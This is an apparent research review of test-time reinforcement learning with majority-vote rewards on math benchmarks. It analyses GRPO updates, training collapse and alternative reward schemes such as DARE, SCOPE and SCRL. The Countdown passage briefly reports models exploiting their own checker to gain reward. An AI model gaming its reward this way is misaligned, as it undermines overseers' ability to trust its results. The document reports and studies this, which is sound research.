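Zuo and colleagues give another reason why training worked on AIME 2024 even though most labels were wrong. They found that 92 percent of the initial rewards were still correct. Many of these were what they call "lucky hits", where a wrong answer differs from a wrong label and so correctly gets a reward of zero. Later in training, the share of correct labels rarely exceeded one half, but the share of correct rewards stayed above 75 percent.

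The model cannot learn the right answer to a question from lucky hits, though. Suppose a wrong answer wins with one sixth of the votes. Under GRPO, each rollout that gave it gets an advantage of +2.24, and every other rollout gets −0.45, whether it was right or wrong. The update therefore lowers the probability of both the right answer and the losing wrong answers.

Zuo and colleagues note that a weaker model can get more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes. If 32 rollouts give 32 different wrong answers, the first becomes the label, and 31 of the 32 rewards are right because those answers are wrong and don't match the label. But there is no right answer to reinforce. High reward accuracy on hard questions mainly shows that the model had little accuracy to lose. Lucky hits could still help on other questions, because most of the rollouts that the update discourages are wrong and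 may share habits that cause errors there too.

### How training on one question affects another

The sharpening theorem applies to each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose that on every question, a model uses a careful method in 40 percent of rollouts and a careless one in 60 percent. The careful method is always right. On 60 percent of the questions, the careless method's errors are scattered, so the right answer wins the vote. On the other 40 percent, the careless method always makes the same error, which gets the most votes.

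Under GRPO, each question of the first kind pushes the model towards the careful method, and each question of the second kind pushes it equally hard towards the careless one. The first kind is more common, so the model uses the careful method more and more often. Once it does so in more than half of its rollouts, the right answer also wins the vote on questions of the second kind. Accuracy then rises towards 100 percent, although only 60 percent of the labels were right at the start. If the second kind had been more common, the model would have shifted to the careless method and accuracy would have fallen towards zero.

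The limit on what the votes can reveal, I(A;q), applies to one question at a time. Votes on other questions can add information by helping to show which of the model's methods is reliable. That information was already in the model, so the example doesn't conflict with the inequality for closed loops.

Some experiments suggest that such transfer occurs. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, it also improved on the others. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports a harsher test, which used 32 training problems chosen because a wrong answer had won more than 40 percent of 64 votes. In a few early steps, only one or two labels were right, and after step 100 none were. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose, so correct labels can't explain the gain.

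One habit that transfers easily is finishing an answer properly. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, with responses limited to 3,072 tokens:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length before | Average length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 tokens | 624 tokens |
| Hardest level | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 tokens | 985 tokens |

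Before training, the model did worse on the easiest problems than on the next three levels, and its responses to them were the longest, so difficulty was not its main problem. Many responses probably continued past the solution or hit the length limit. A model can learn to stop in time without any information about the right answers.

A comparison with the instruction-tuned version of the same model supports this reading. On MATH-500, TTRL raised the untuned model's accuracy from 32.7 to 73.0 percent. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used slightly different sampling settings, the tuned version started at 73.2 percent and rose to 77.9. Most of the untuned model's gain may therefore reflect skills that ordinary instruction tuning also provides.

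Wang, Wang and colleagues also mention contamination, where a model saw the benchmark during its original training. Sharpening could then bring out remembered answers and raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

### Gains beyond the initial majority

If training only made the initial majority answers more likely, a single rollout of the trained model could never be right more often than the initial model's majority vote. A score above that vote's accuracy would show that training had changed some majority answers from wrong to right. This test needs an initial vote over many samples, because a small vote can miss the answer the model was already most likely to give.

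*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares the accuracy of a majority vote over 1,024 answers per question before TTRL with that of a single rollout afterward. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy was 37.3 percent for the initial majority and 48.9 percent for the single rollout after training. For the 7B model, the figures were 50.8 and 68.1 percent. The paper labels these as AIME 2024 results, but the trained scores are the ones Zuo and colleagues report for AMC. That test has 83 problems, so the gains amount to about 10 and 14 problems. Too few votes can't explain the gains, because the smaller model's initial majority was already at its most accurate with 32 votes.

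Zuo and colleagues attribute such gains to the fact that TTRL takes a new vote at every step, so a better model also produces better labels. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe a similar effect in a related method, where a model scores several of its own responses and trains on the best one. They assume that improvement slows in proportion as the gap between a typical response and the selected one closes. If selected responses stayed as good as they were at the start, the total improvement would equal the initial gap, G. If they improve at a fraction r of the speed of typical responses, and the gap eventually closes, the total is

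G / (1 − r).

When r is one half, the model improves by twice the initial gap. Sun and colleagues measure quality by the probability the model assigns to its own responses, so their equations would fit equally well if the model were becoming more confident in wrong answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked individual MATH-500 problems during training. Llama-3.2-3B came to solve about 90 percent of the problems that its initial majority vote had got right, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came to solve nearly all of them. Both models lost a few of these problems and solved some that the initial vote had got wrong. Some of the latter may not be new, since the initial vote used only 32 rollouts.

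Even the result with 1,024 votes doesn't show that the models learned new mathematics. The models were not instruction-tuned, and their initial votes may have been poor partly because so many rollouts went wrong before reaching an answer. The evidence would be stronger if the model already finished its answers before this training and was tested on questions it did not train on. It would be stronger still if the trained model regularly solved problems that the initial model had never solved in a thousand attempts. None of the experiments described here meets all of these conditions.

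### Information that a limited observer can use

Mutual information does not register sharpening as a gain, because it assumes an observer who can make any possible use of the data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* replaces this observer with one who is limited to a set V of prediction methods. The remaining uncertainty about A, given data X, is the lowest average loss that any of these methods achieves:

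H_V(A|X) = min E[−log₂ f(A|X)], over all methods f in V.

Here f(A|X) is the probability that the method gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Usable information is the reduction in this loss,

I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|X),

where H_V(A) is the lowest loss that the methods achieve without the data. V must allow the observer to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, it equals mutual information.

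Suppose an observer can either ignore the model or adopt its answer probabilities as a forecast. In the example with seven candidate answers, ignoring the model leaves 2.81 bits of uncertainty. Adopting its forecast, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, leaves −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32 bits, so the observer can use 1.49 bits. After training raises that probability to 99.9 percent, the observer can use almost all 2.81 bits. An observer who could pick out the model's most probable answer could already use all 2.81 bits before training.

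Sharpening can also reduce usable information while accuracy rises. Suppose the model's most likely answer has a 40 percent share on every question. On a fifth of the questions, that answer is wrong and the right one has a 10 percent share. If training raises the most likely answer's share to 99.9 percent everywhere, accuracy rises from 34 to 80 percent. But where that answer is wrong, the right one now has a chance of only about one in 6,000. The loss from those forecasts is so large that usable information falls from 1.09 to 0.30 bits for the observer who adopts the model's forecast.

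*From Entropy to Epiplexity* measures how much a computationally limited observer can learn from data, without specifying what the observer wants to predict. A dataset can be described by a program that captures its patterns, plus whatever the program fails to predict. In the shortest such description that the observer's computation allows, epiplexity is the information in the program, and the rest is what looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced it. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

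The paper's examples include AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, and both the rules and the training algorithm are short, so classical measures imply that the resulting network contains little information. Most of what the network learned came from computation, which can also uncover the answer to a mathematical question. But the rules of a game determine who won, so AlphaZero's reward depended on the true outcome, whereas the majority reward does not depend on the correct answer. Epiplexity measures only how much structure there is to learn, including consistent mistakes, and not whether that structure is useful for a given task.

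Sometimes a model can compute a useful check itself. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is hard to find but easy to check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes training two Qwen3 models with their own verdicts as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, when the models began to exploit the checker, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller untuned model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. The verdicts came from the model's own weights, so the improvement shows how computation can help without an answer key.

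*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the questions as well, starting only from topic names. The model also writes an answer and an explanation for each question. It then has to reach the same answer without seeing the answer or explanation, for both the original question and a paraphrase. A teacher version of the model is given the answer and explanation, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities from the question alone. This raised Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 10.2 points. Sick and colleagues argue that when the reward is for agreeing with a generated answer, the training signal can only be as good as that answer, while a teacher given the answer can add other knowledge. TTRL partly avoids that limit by generating new labels as the model changes.

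### When training collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds that gains from the majority reward tend not to last on large training sets. The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, accuracy on three competition benchmarks rose at least as fast as it did with an answer key. Later, accuracy fell while the average majority reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems.

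Collapse also came sooner with more rollouts per question. It came within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass. This is consistent with the earlier result that extra votes make a wrong favourite more certain to win. Splitting each batch into updates on single examples caused collapse within 20 steps, because the model had changed by the time it trained on the later rewards. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

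Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause collapse, but training on 512 or more did. The paper suggests that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, and reports that the model moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. Small sets may also have avoided collapse for a simpler reason. With 32 problems, the votes soon became nearly unanimous, and a unanimous vote produces no update under GRPO. Larger sets kept supplying questions on which the votes were still divided.

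The paper therefore describes training on a small set of test questions as a safe use of the majority reward, but Wang, Wang and colleagues' results show that a small set does not guarantee safety. Two of their three collapses occurred on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. Those models started with less than 1 percent accuracy, so there were hardly any right answers to reinforce.

How long a model lasts before collapsing seems to indicate how much it would gain from training with an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* defines the collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are right, which requires nearly unanimous votes for wrong answers. Of the seven models tested, the first to collapse did so at step 34 and gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024 from training with an answer key. The last collapsed at step 383 and gained 17.1 points.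 The five in between ranked in the same order on both measures, except for one tie in the gains. The only two models outside the Qwen family collapsed first, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between model families.

Finding the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with an answer key. The paper also lists this method as needing no correct answers, which is true of the training but not of measuring whether rewards are right. The majority's share of answers can't replace that measurement as a warning sign, because it approached 100 percent both in the stable run on 32 problems and in the AIME 2025 run where accuracy fell to zero.

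## Do rewards built from the whole distribution of answers work better?

Several research teams have replaced the majority reward with one that also uses the minority votes, and most report gains of a few percentage points over TTRL. But nearly all of these rewards also use evidence other than the vote counts, such as the model's confidence during generation. Where researchers removed that evidence, most of the gain disappeared.

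### The share that normalization puts back

The majority reward gives each matching rollout a reward of 1, whether 30 or 90 percent of the rollouts agree. GRPO reintroduces this share when it normalizes the rewards. If a fraction s of the rollouts match the label, the rewards have mean s and standard deviation √(s(1 − s)), so each matching rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and each of the others gets −√(s/(1 − s)). Multiplying the first advantage by s gives the total push towards the label, √(s(1 − s)).

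| Majority's share | Matching rollout | Other rollout | Total push towards the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | +1.53 | −0.65 | 0.46 |

So a 30 percent majority produces an update about one and a half times as strong as a 90 percent majority does. This would be sensible with an answer key, because a right answer with a 30 percent share has more room to grow. But when the label comes from a majority vote, many of the strongest updates go to labels that are less likely to be right. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive the advantage of a rollout that matches the majority label and argue that it amplifies errors when the vote is weak.

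Mehrish and Vascon point out that shrinking the reward on questions with weak majorities would not help, because dividing by the rewards' standard deviation cancels the change. They instead multiply each question's whole contribution to the training loss by a measure of how coherent its rollouts are.

### What the frequency reward changes

The frequency reward keeps more of the vote, since a group's answers and rewards together determine the full vote counts. An answer gains probability under GRPO if its reward is above the group's average. With the frequency reward, an answer with share p earns p, and the average reward is the sum of the squared shares, Σp². An answer therefore gains only if

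p > Σp².

Suppose a wrong answer has a share of 0.5, the right answer has 0.3, and two other wrong answers have 0.1 each. The sum of the squared shares is 0.36, which is more than 0.3, so the right answer's share still falls. After normalization, rollouts with the right answer get −0.38 instead of the −1 they would get under the majority reward, and rollouts with the leading wrong answer get +0.90 instead of +1.

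The right answer loses probability more slowly under the frequency reward than under the majority reward, but it ends at nearly the same level. If we treat the answer probabilities as directly adjustable, both rewards raise the odds of the leading answer over every other answer at each step. When the leading answer reaches 90 percent, the right answer has about 7 percent under the frequency reward and 6 percent under the majority reward.

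A right answer in second place can gain at first if the leading answer's share is small enough. In the grid example with the top two counts swapped, 16 has 14 votes and the right answer, 30, has 11. The vote share for 30 is 0.344 and the sum of squared shares is 0.338, so each rollout that answers 30 gets an advantage of +0.05, compared with −0.88 under the majority reward. But each rollout that answers 16 gets +0.83. Once the leader has half of the votes, no other answer can gain, because its share p would exceed the sum of squares only if p(1 − p) were greater than 1/4, which is impossible.

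The frequency reward and the majority reward produce the same update on yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, the frequency reward takes only two values, the higher one for the more common answer, and normalization converts any such reward into the same two advantages. The updates can therefore differ only when at least three answers receive votes.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyzes the same comparison between p and Σp² with an additional pull of strength c towards giving all n answers equal probability. Suppose one answer leads with probability M, below one half, and the others are equal. The leader then grows if c is less than

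n M(1 − M)/(n − 1),

and otherwise all the answers become equally probable. With four answers and a leader at 40 percent, the threshold is 0.32. A pull of 0.1 would stop the leader at about 92 percent, leaving each of the others just under 3 percent. Exploration of this kind can keep minority answers alive or erase the result of the vote, but it treats all answers alike, so it can't favour the right one.

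### Does the frequency reward remove the bias?

Du and colleagues justify their approach with Proposition 2.3, which concerns rollouts that share a hidden influence, Z. They argue that the average reward based on vote shares depends only on the model's overall answer probabilities, p(y), and not on the probabilities given a particular Z, p(y|Z). For the frequency reward, the proposition gives an average of Σp(y)².

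The proof correctly shows that each answer's average vote share equals its overall probability. It then treats the share as if it were unrelated to the rollout that receives the reward. But that rollout belongs to the same group, and the same Z influenced all of its members. With M rollouts, the average frequency reward is actually

1/M + (1 − 1/M) × [Σp(y)² + ΣVar(p(y|Z))],

where each variance measures how much an answer's probability changes with Z. The average therefore does depend on the hidden influence, contrary to the proposition.

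Suppose there are two answers, and Z is equally likely to give the first one a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Averaged over Z, each answer has probability 0.5, so the proposition gives an average reward of 0.5. With 32 rollouts, the true average reward is 0.83, because most rollouts in a group agree with one another whichever answer Z makes more likely.

As with Theorem 2.2, the error may matter little in practice, because GRPO subtracts the average reward. A more serious objection applies even if the proposition is true. The quantity Σp(y)² is largest when the model always gives the same answer, whichever answer that is. Maximizing it therefore leads to the kind of collapse that Du and colleagues want to prevent. They state the assumption that more probable answers are more likely to be right, but majority voting relies on the same assumption.

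### How DARE builds its reward

DARE, the method of Du and colleagues, starts from the vote counts but soon adds other information. For each answer, it computes the average token entropy of the rollouts that reached it. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is low when the model writes with confidence. DARE then takes these steps:

1. Divide each answer's vote count by its average token entropy, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This weighted share is the basic reward.
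2. Add an exploration bonus, α(1 − s)(1 − u), where s is the answer's ordinary vote share, u is its average token entropy and α sets the size of the bonus.
3. Drop answers whose weighted share is below a threshold, and recompute the rewards of those that remain.
4. Update the model with GRPO.

The first step can change which answer leads. On AIME 2024, Yan and colleagues measured an average token entropy of 0.208 in Qwen2.5-3B's right rollouts and 0.288 in its wrong ones. If we use those values in the swapped grid example, the right answer, 30, gets a weighted share of 0.42 and the wrong answer, 16, gets 0.39. On AMC the averages were closer, at 0.225 and 0.279, and 16 would stay just ahead with those values. These averages pool easy and hard questions, so the difference between right and wrong rollouts on the same question may be smaller.

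The exploration bonus, which is meant to help rare answers, has an effect only when answers differ in token entropy. If every answer had the same u, the reward would be a constant plus a positive multiple of s, and normalization would reduce it to the plain frequency reward. So apart from the pruning, everything DARE adds to the frequency reward comes from token entropy, which the vote counts do not contain.

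Du and colleagues tested the components separately on two small models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7 | 28.6 | 11.5 | 32.6 |
| Majority reward (TTRL) | 15.8 | 47.3 | 24.0 | 52.9 |
| Weighted shares | 16.6 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 53.8 |
| Weighted shares and bonus | 17.2 | 48.1 | 24.3 | 54.9 |
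| Weighted shares and pruning | 17.5 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 54.8 |
| Full DARE | 19.8 | 50.2 | 26.3 | 55.7 |

On AIME 2024, the majority reward raises the first model from 7.7 to 15.8 percent, and the distribution-based reward raises it to 16.6. The DARE paper concludes that the distribution-based reward provides the dominant gain because it compares 16.6 with 7.7 rather than with 15.8. The weighted shares add 0.7 to 0.9 points over TTRL in each column, between a fifth and a third of DARE's total advantage. Even this gain may come from the token entropy, since the experiments do not include a reward based on the vote counts alone.

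AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 0.8 points is about a quarter of a problem, and DARE's full advantage of 4 points is 1.2 problems. When Mehrish and Vascon trained the same model on the same benchmark with the majority reward, the standard deviation across three runs was 5.5 points. A single comparison on AIME therefore can't establish a difference of 4 points, although the differences consistently favor DARE across benchmarks, which is some evidence that it helps.

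DARE's advantage over TTRL was smaller for larger models. Averaged over five benchmarks, DARE beat TTRL by 2.6 and 2.0 points on the two small models, but by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Qwen3-4B, DARE did slightly worse than TTRL on AIME 2024 and GPQA.

### Rewards for minority answers

SCOPE, a method from *Beyond Majority Voting* (Weiqin Wang, Yile Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives one question several labels so that minority answers can earn rewards. It divides the question's rollouts into subgroups. It labels each subgroup by drawing a random sample, with replacement, from all the rollouts and taking a vote within that sample. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if it matches its own subgroup's label.

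All subgroups get the same label when the vote is lopsided, but some get the runner-up when it is close. In the swapped grid example, with 32 equally weighted rollouts in each random sample, about a quarter of the subgroups would get the right answer, 30, as their label. The expected reward would equal the frequency reward if each sample contained a single rollout, and the majority reward if the samples were very large. SCOPE's subgroups therefore preserve some information about the margin, but the most popular answer still gets the highest average reward.

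SCOPE also weights the votes by confidence. To measure confidence, it splits each rollout into steps at blank lines, measures how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a few tokens in each step, and averages over the steps. It chooses the size of the subgroups by balancing the fraction of rollouts that match their subgroup's label and the number of different labels per subgroup.

In the team's own tests, SCOPE beat TTRL on average for all four models they trained. Over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, average accuracy rose from 37.0 to 41.4 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 58.2 to 62.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. With a single group, the confidence weights raised the share of correct labels from TTRL's 25.4 percent to 29.6 percent, and choosing the subgroup size automatically raised it to 30.7 percent.

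A second team, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), got less uniform results with SCOPE. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, they compared it with TTRL and their own method, TTRL-Guard. One part of TTRL-Guard rewards minority answers using only the vote counts and their history. When a question's majority label has been changing often, any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes earns a small reward. In the swapped grid example, the answer 30 would qualify with 11 of 32 votes. The table gives average accuracy on the same four benchmarks.

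| Model | TTRL | Minority rewards alone | Full TTRL-Guard | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 59.5 |

The second column is some of the best evidence that the minority votes themselves are useful. The gains range from 1.8 to 3.5 points, but on Qwen2.5-7B more than half of the gain comes from AIME 2025, where the improvement is equivalent to solving little more than one extra problem.

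Lin and colleagues also explain why timing could matter. They tracked the MATH-500 problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse or was always wrong. Early in training, the right answer won the vote on these problems about 58 percent of the time, but by the final third it almost never did. A reward that slows the decline of the right answer gives the model more time to improve through its training on other questions. The small reward goes to every sufficiently popular minority answer, so it can have this effect without identifying the right one.

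### Smaller updates for weaker majorities

A method can also use the vote counts to decide when not to reinforce any answer. Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, accepts the majority label only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the grid example, the top answer has 44 percent of the votes but leads by only 9 points, so SCRL withholds the label. This prevents a harmful update when the top answer is 16, but also a useful one when it is 30.

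SCRL also gives negative labels to answers that are probably wrong. An answer gets one if it has less than 12.5 percent of the votes and its rollouts have at least average token entropy. In the grid example, the answer 25, with two votes, would qualify if its token entropy were high enough. With the negative label alone, normalization would give its two rollouts −3.87 and all the others +0.26. The update would then discourage an unlikely answer while reinforcing the two leading answers, 30 and 16, equally.

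The reward also includes a small penalty for high token entropy. By the method's formulas, when SCRL assigns no labels, this penalty is the only difference between rollouts. GRPO then scales that difference up to full strength, so the model still gets an update, but one that favors rollouts with lower token entropy instead of following the vote.

With 32 rollouts per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy over five benchmarks from TTRL's 33.1 percent to 34.7. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the average rose from 41.6 to 49.3, but 5.4 of those 7.7 points came from one benchmark, Minerva, a set of mathematical problems based on physics. TTRL peaked there at 14.5 percent before getting worse, while SCRL reached 41.6. The smaller model did worse on Minerva with SCRL than with TTRL. Yan and colleagues say SCRL withheld labels too often because the votes were scattered, partly by equivalent answers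 in different notation.

SCRL also preserved more of the model's variety than TTRL did. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on AIME 2025 with each method, then given 16 attempts at each AMC problem. The original model got at least one attempt right on 67.5 percent of the problems, the SCRL model on 60.2 percent and the TTRL model on 54.2 percent.

Haoyu Wang and colleagues' more cautious method, PC-Dr.DPO, adjusts each update to the majority's share. Each training pair ranks a rollout with the chosen answer above one with a different answer. Let ν be the probability that the current model assigns to that order. The pair's weight is proportional to ν^(1/β), where β is a constant times the majority's share. When the majority is weak, β is small, and the weight is concentrated on pairs that the model already ranks in that order. Those pairs need little further change, so the update tends to be smaller.

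For example, suppose two pairs have ν equal to 0.8 and 0.5. The size of each pair's contribution depends on 1 − ν, which is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The weighted average of these is 0.32 when β is 1 and 0.24 when β is 0.25. But β makes no difference to the first gradient step of each update, because the method compares the model with its own previous version and the two are still identical at that point. This makes ν one half for every pair. The majority's share can affect training only when the method takes further steps on the same rollouts.

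PC-Dr.DPO also changes how the label is chosen. From the second update on, it scores each rollout by how much the previous update raised its probability, then selects the answer whose rollouts have the highest total score. The vote counts do not contain this information.

Haoyu Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Those 24 consist of 18 wins, four ties and the two AIME 2025 runs in which every method collapsed. The largest gains came where TTRL failed. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 45.3 percent instead of 10.9.

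### Evidence from the reasoning

A different approach, self-reflective TTRL, has the model judge the reasoning behind each answer. Wu, Tan and colleagues propose it in a separate paper also titled *Beyond Majority Voting*. They group the rollouts by final answer, choose one representative from each group and shorten it to its main steps. The model then compares the shortened solutions and selects the most plausible one, whose answer becomes the label.

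This method makes less direct use of the vote counts than majority voting, because an answer with 14 votes and one with two votes each contribute one candidate. It recovers the reasoning that the usual procedure discards when it extracts the final answers. The extra computation may also help, as it did when models checked their own solutions to the Countdown task. But the judge is the same model that wrote the solutions, so it may fail to detect its own misconceptions.

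Self-reflective TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.1 to 55.8 percent. The final accuracy was 9.1 points higher than standard TTRL's, a difference of nearly three problems. Mehrish and Vascon found a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three TTRL runs with this model and benchmark, so this difference is harder to attribute to chance than DARE's.

Mehrish and Vascon's method, CoRE, links rollouts that share an answer, with stronger links between those whose reasoning is similar and whose tokens the model considered probable. It then selects the group whose members are most strongly connected to one another. Without the confidence weights, a right answer with n votes can beat a wrong one with m votes only if its links are more than (m − 1)/(n − 1) times as strong. In the swapped grid example that factor is 13/10, so the links among the 11 right rollouts would have to be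 more than 30 percent stronger. Higher confidence in the right rollouts would lower this requirement.

CoRE was compared with simpler rewards in the same training program, with three runs for each of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. CoRE, which uses both text similarity and confidence, raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, 1.3 more than the majority reward. A version that used text similarity without confidence gained about a point less than the majority reward, and one that weighted votes by confidence without comparing the text gained about the same as the majority reward.

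### Which gains come from the votes?

Three of the teams tested versions of their methods that rely mainly on the votes. SCOPE without confidence weights uses the vote counts and random resampling. SCRL without its entropy condition gives a negative label to every rare answer, though it may keep the small entropy penalty. PC-Dr.DPO with frequency labels chooses the label by ordinary majority vote but still adjusts the update to the majority's share. The table gives accuracy in percent.

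| Method | Model and benchmark | TTRL | Mainly votes | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 20.4 | 22.5 |
| SCOPE | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 9.9 | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| SCOPE | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| SCOPE | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| SCRL | Qwen2.5-3B, AIME 2025 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| SCRL | Qwen2.5-3B, AMC | 39.4 | 39.3 | 41.5 |
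| PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, AMC | 44.8 | 44.6 | 45.8 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

On average, the versions that rely mainly on votes beat TTRL by 1.1 points, and the full methods beat it by 3.9. So about a quarter of the improvement remains without most of the outside evidence. Only one of the eight vote-based gains exceeds two points, and it equals about 1.2 AIME problems.

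Some of that quarter may have other causes. SCOPE's random labels encourage the model to explore, which could help even if they contained no information about the vote. PC-Dr.DPO replaces GRPO with a different training algorithm and replays old rollouts when a new label conflicts with an earlier unanimous one. Without this replay, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4 to 56.3 percent.

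The most plausible benefit of keeping the vote counts is knowing when to distrust a label. A model that makes smaller updates after close votes should reinforce fewer accidental majorities. SCRL and PC-Dr.DPO did make their largest gains on benchmarks where TTRL deteriorated, but neither team ran its vote-based version on those benchmarks, so it is unknown how much the votes contributed there.

A direct test would train the same model with the majority reward and the plain frequency reward, using the same algorithm and many runs. Yes-or-no questions would serve as a control, because the two rewards should give identical updates on them. None of these teams reports such a test.
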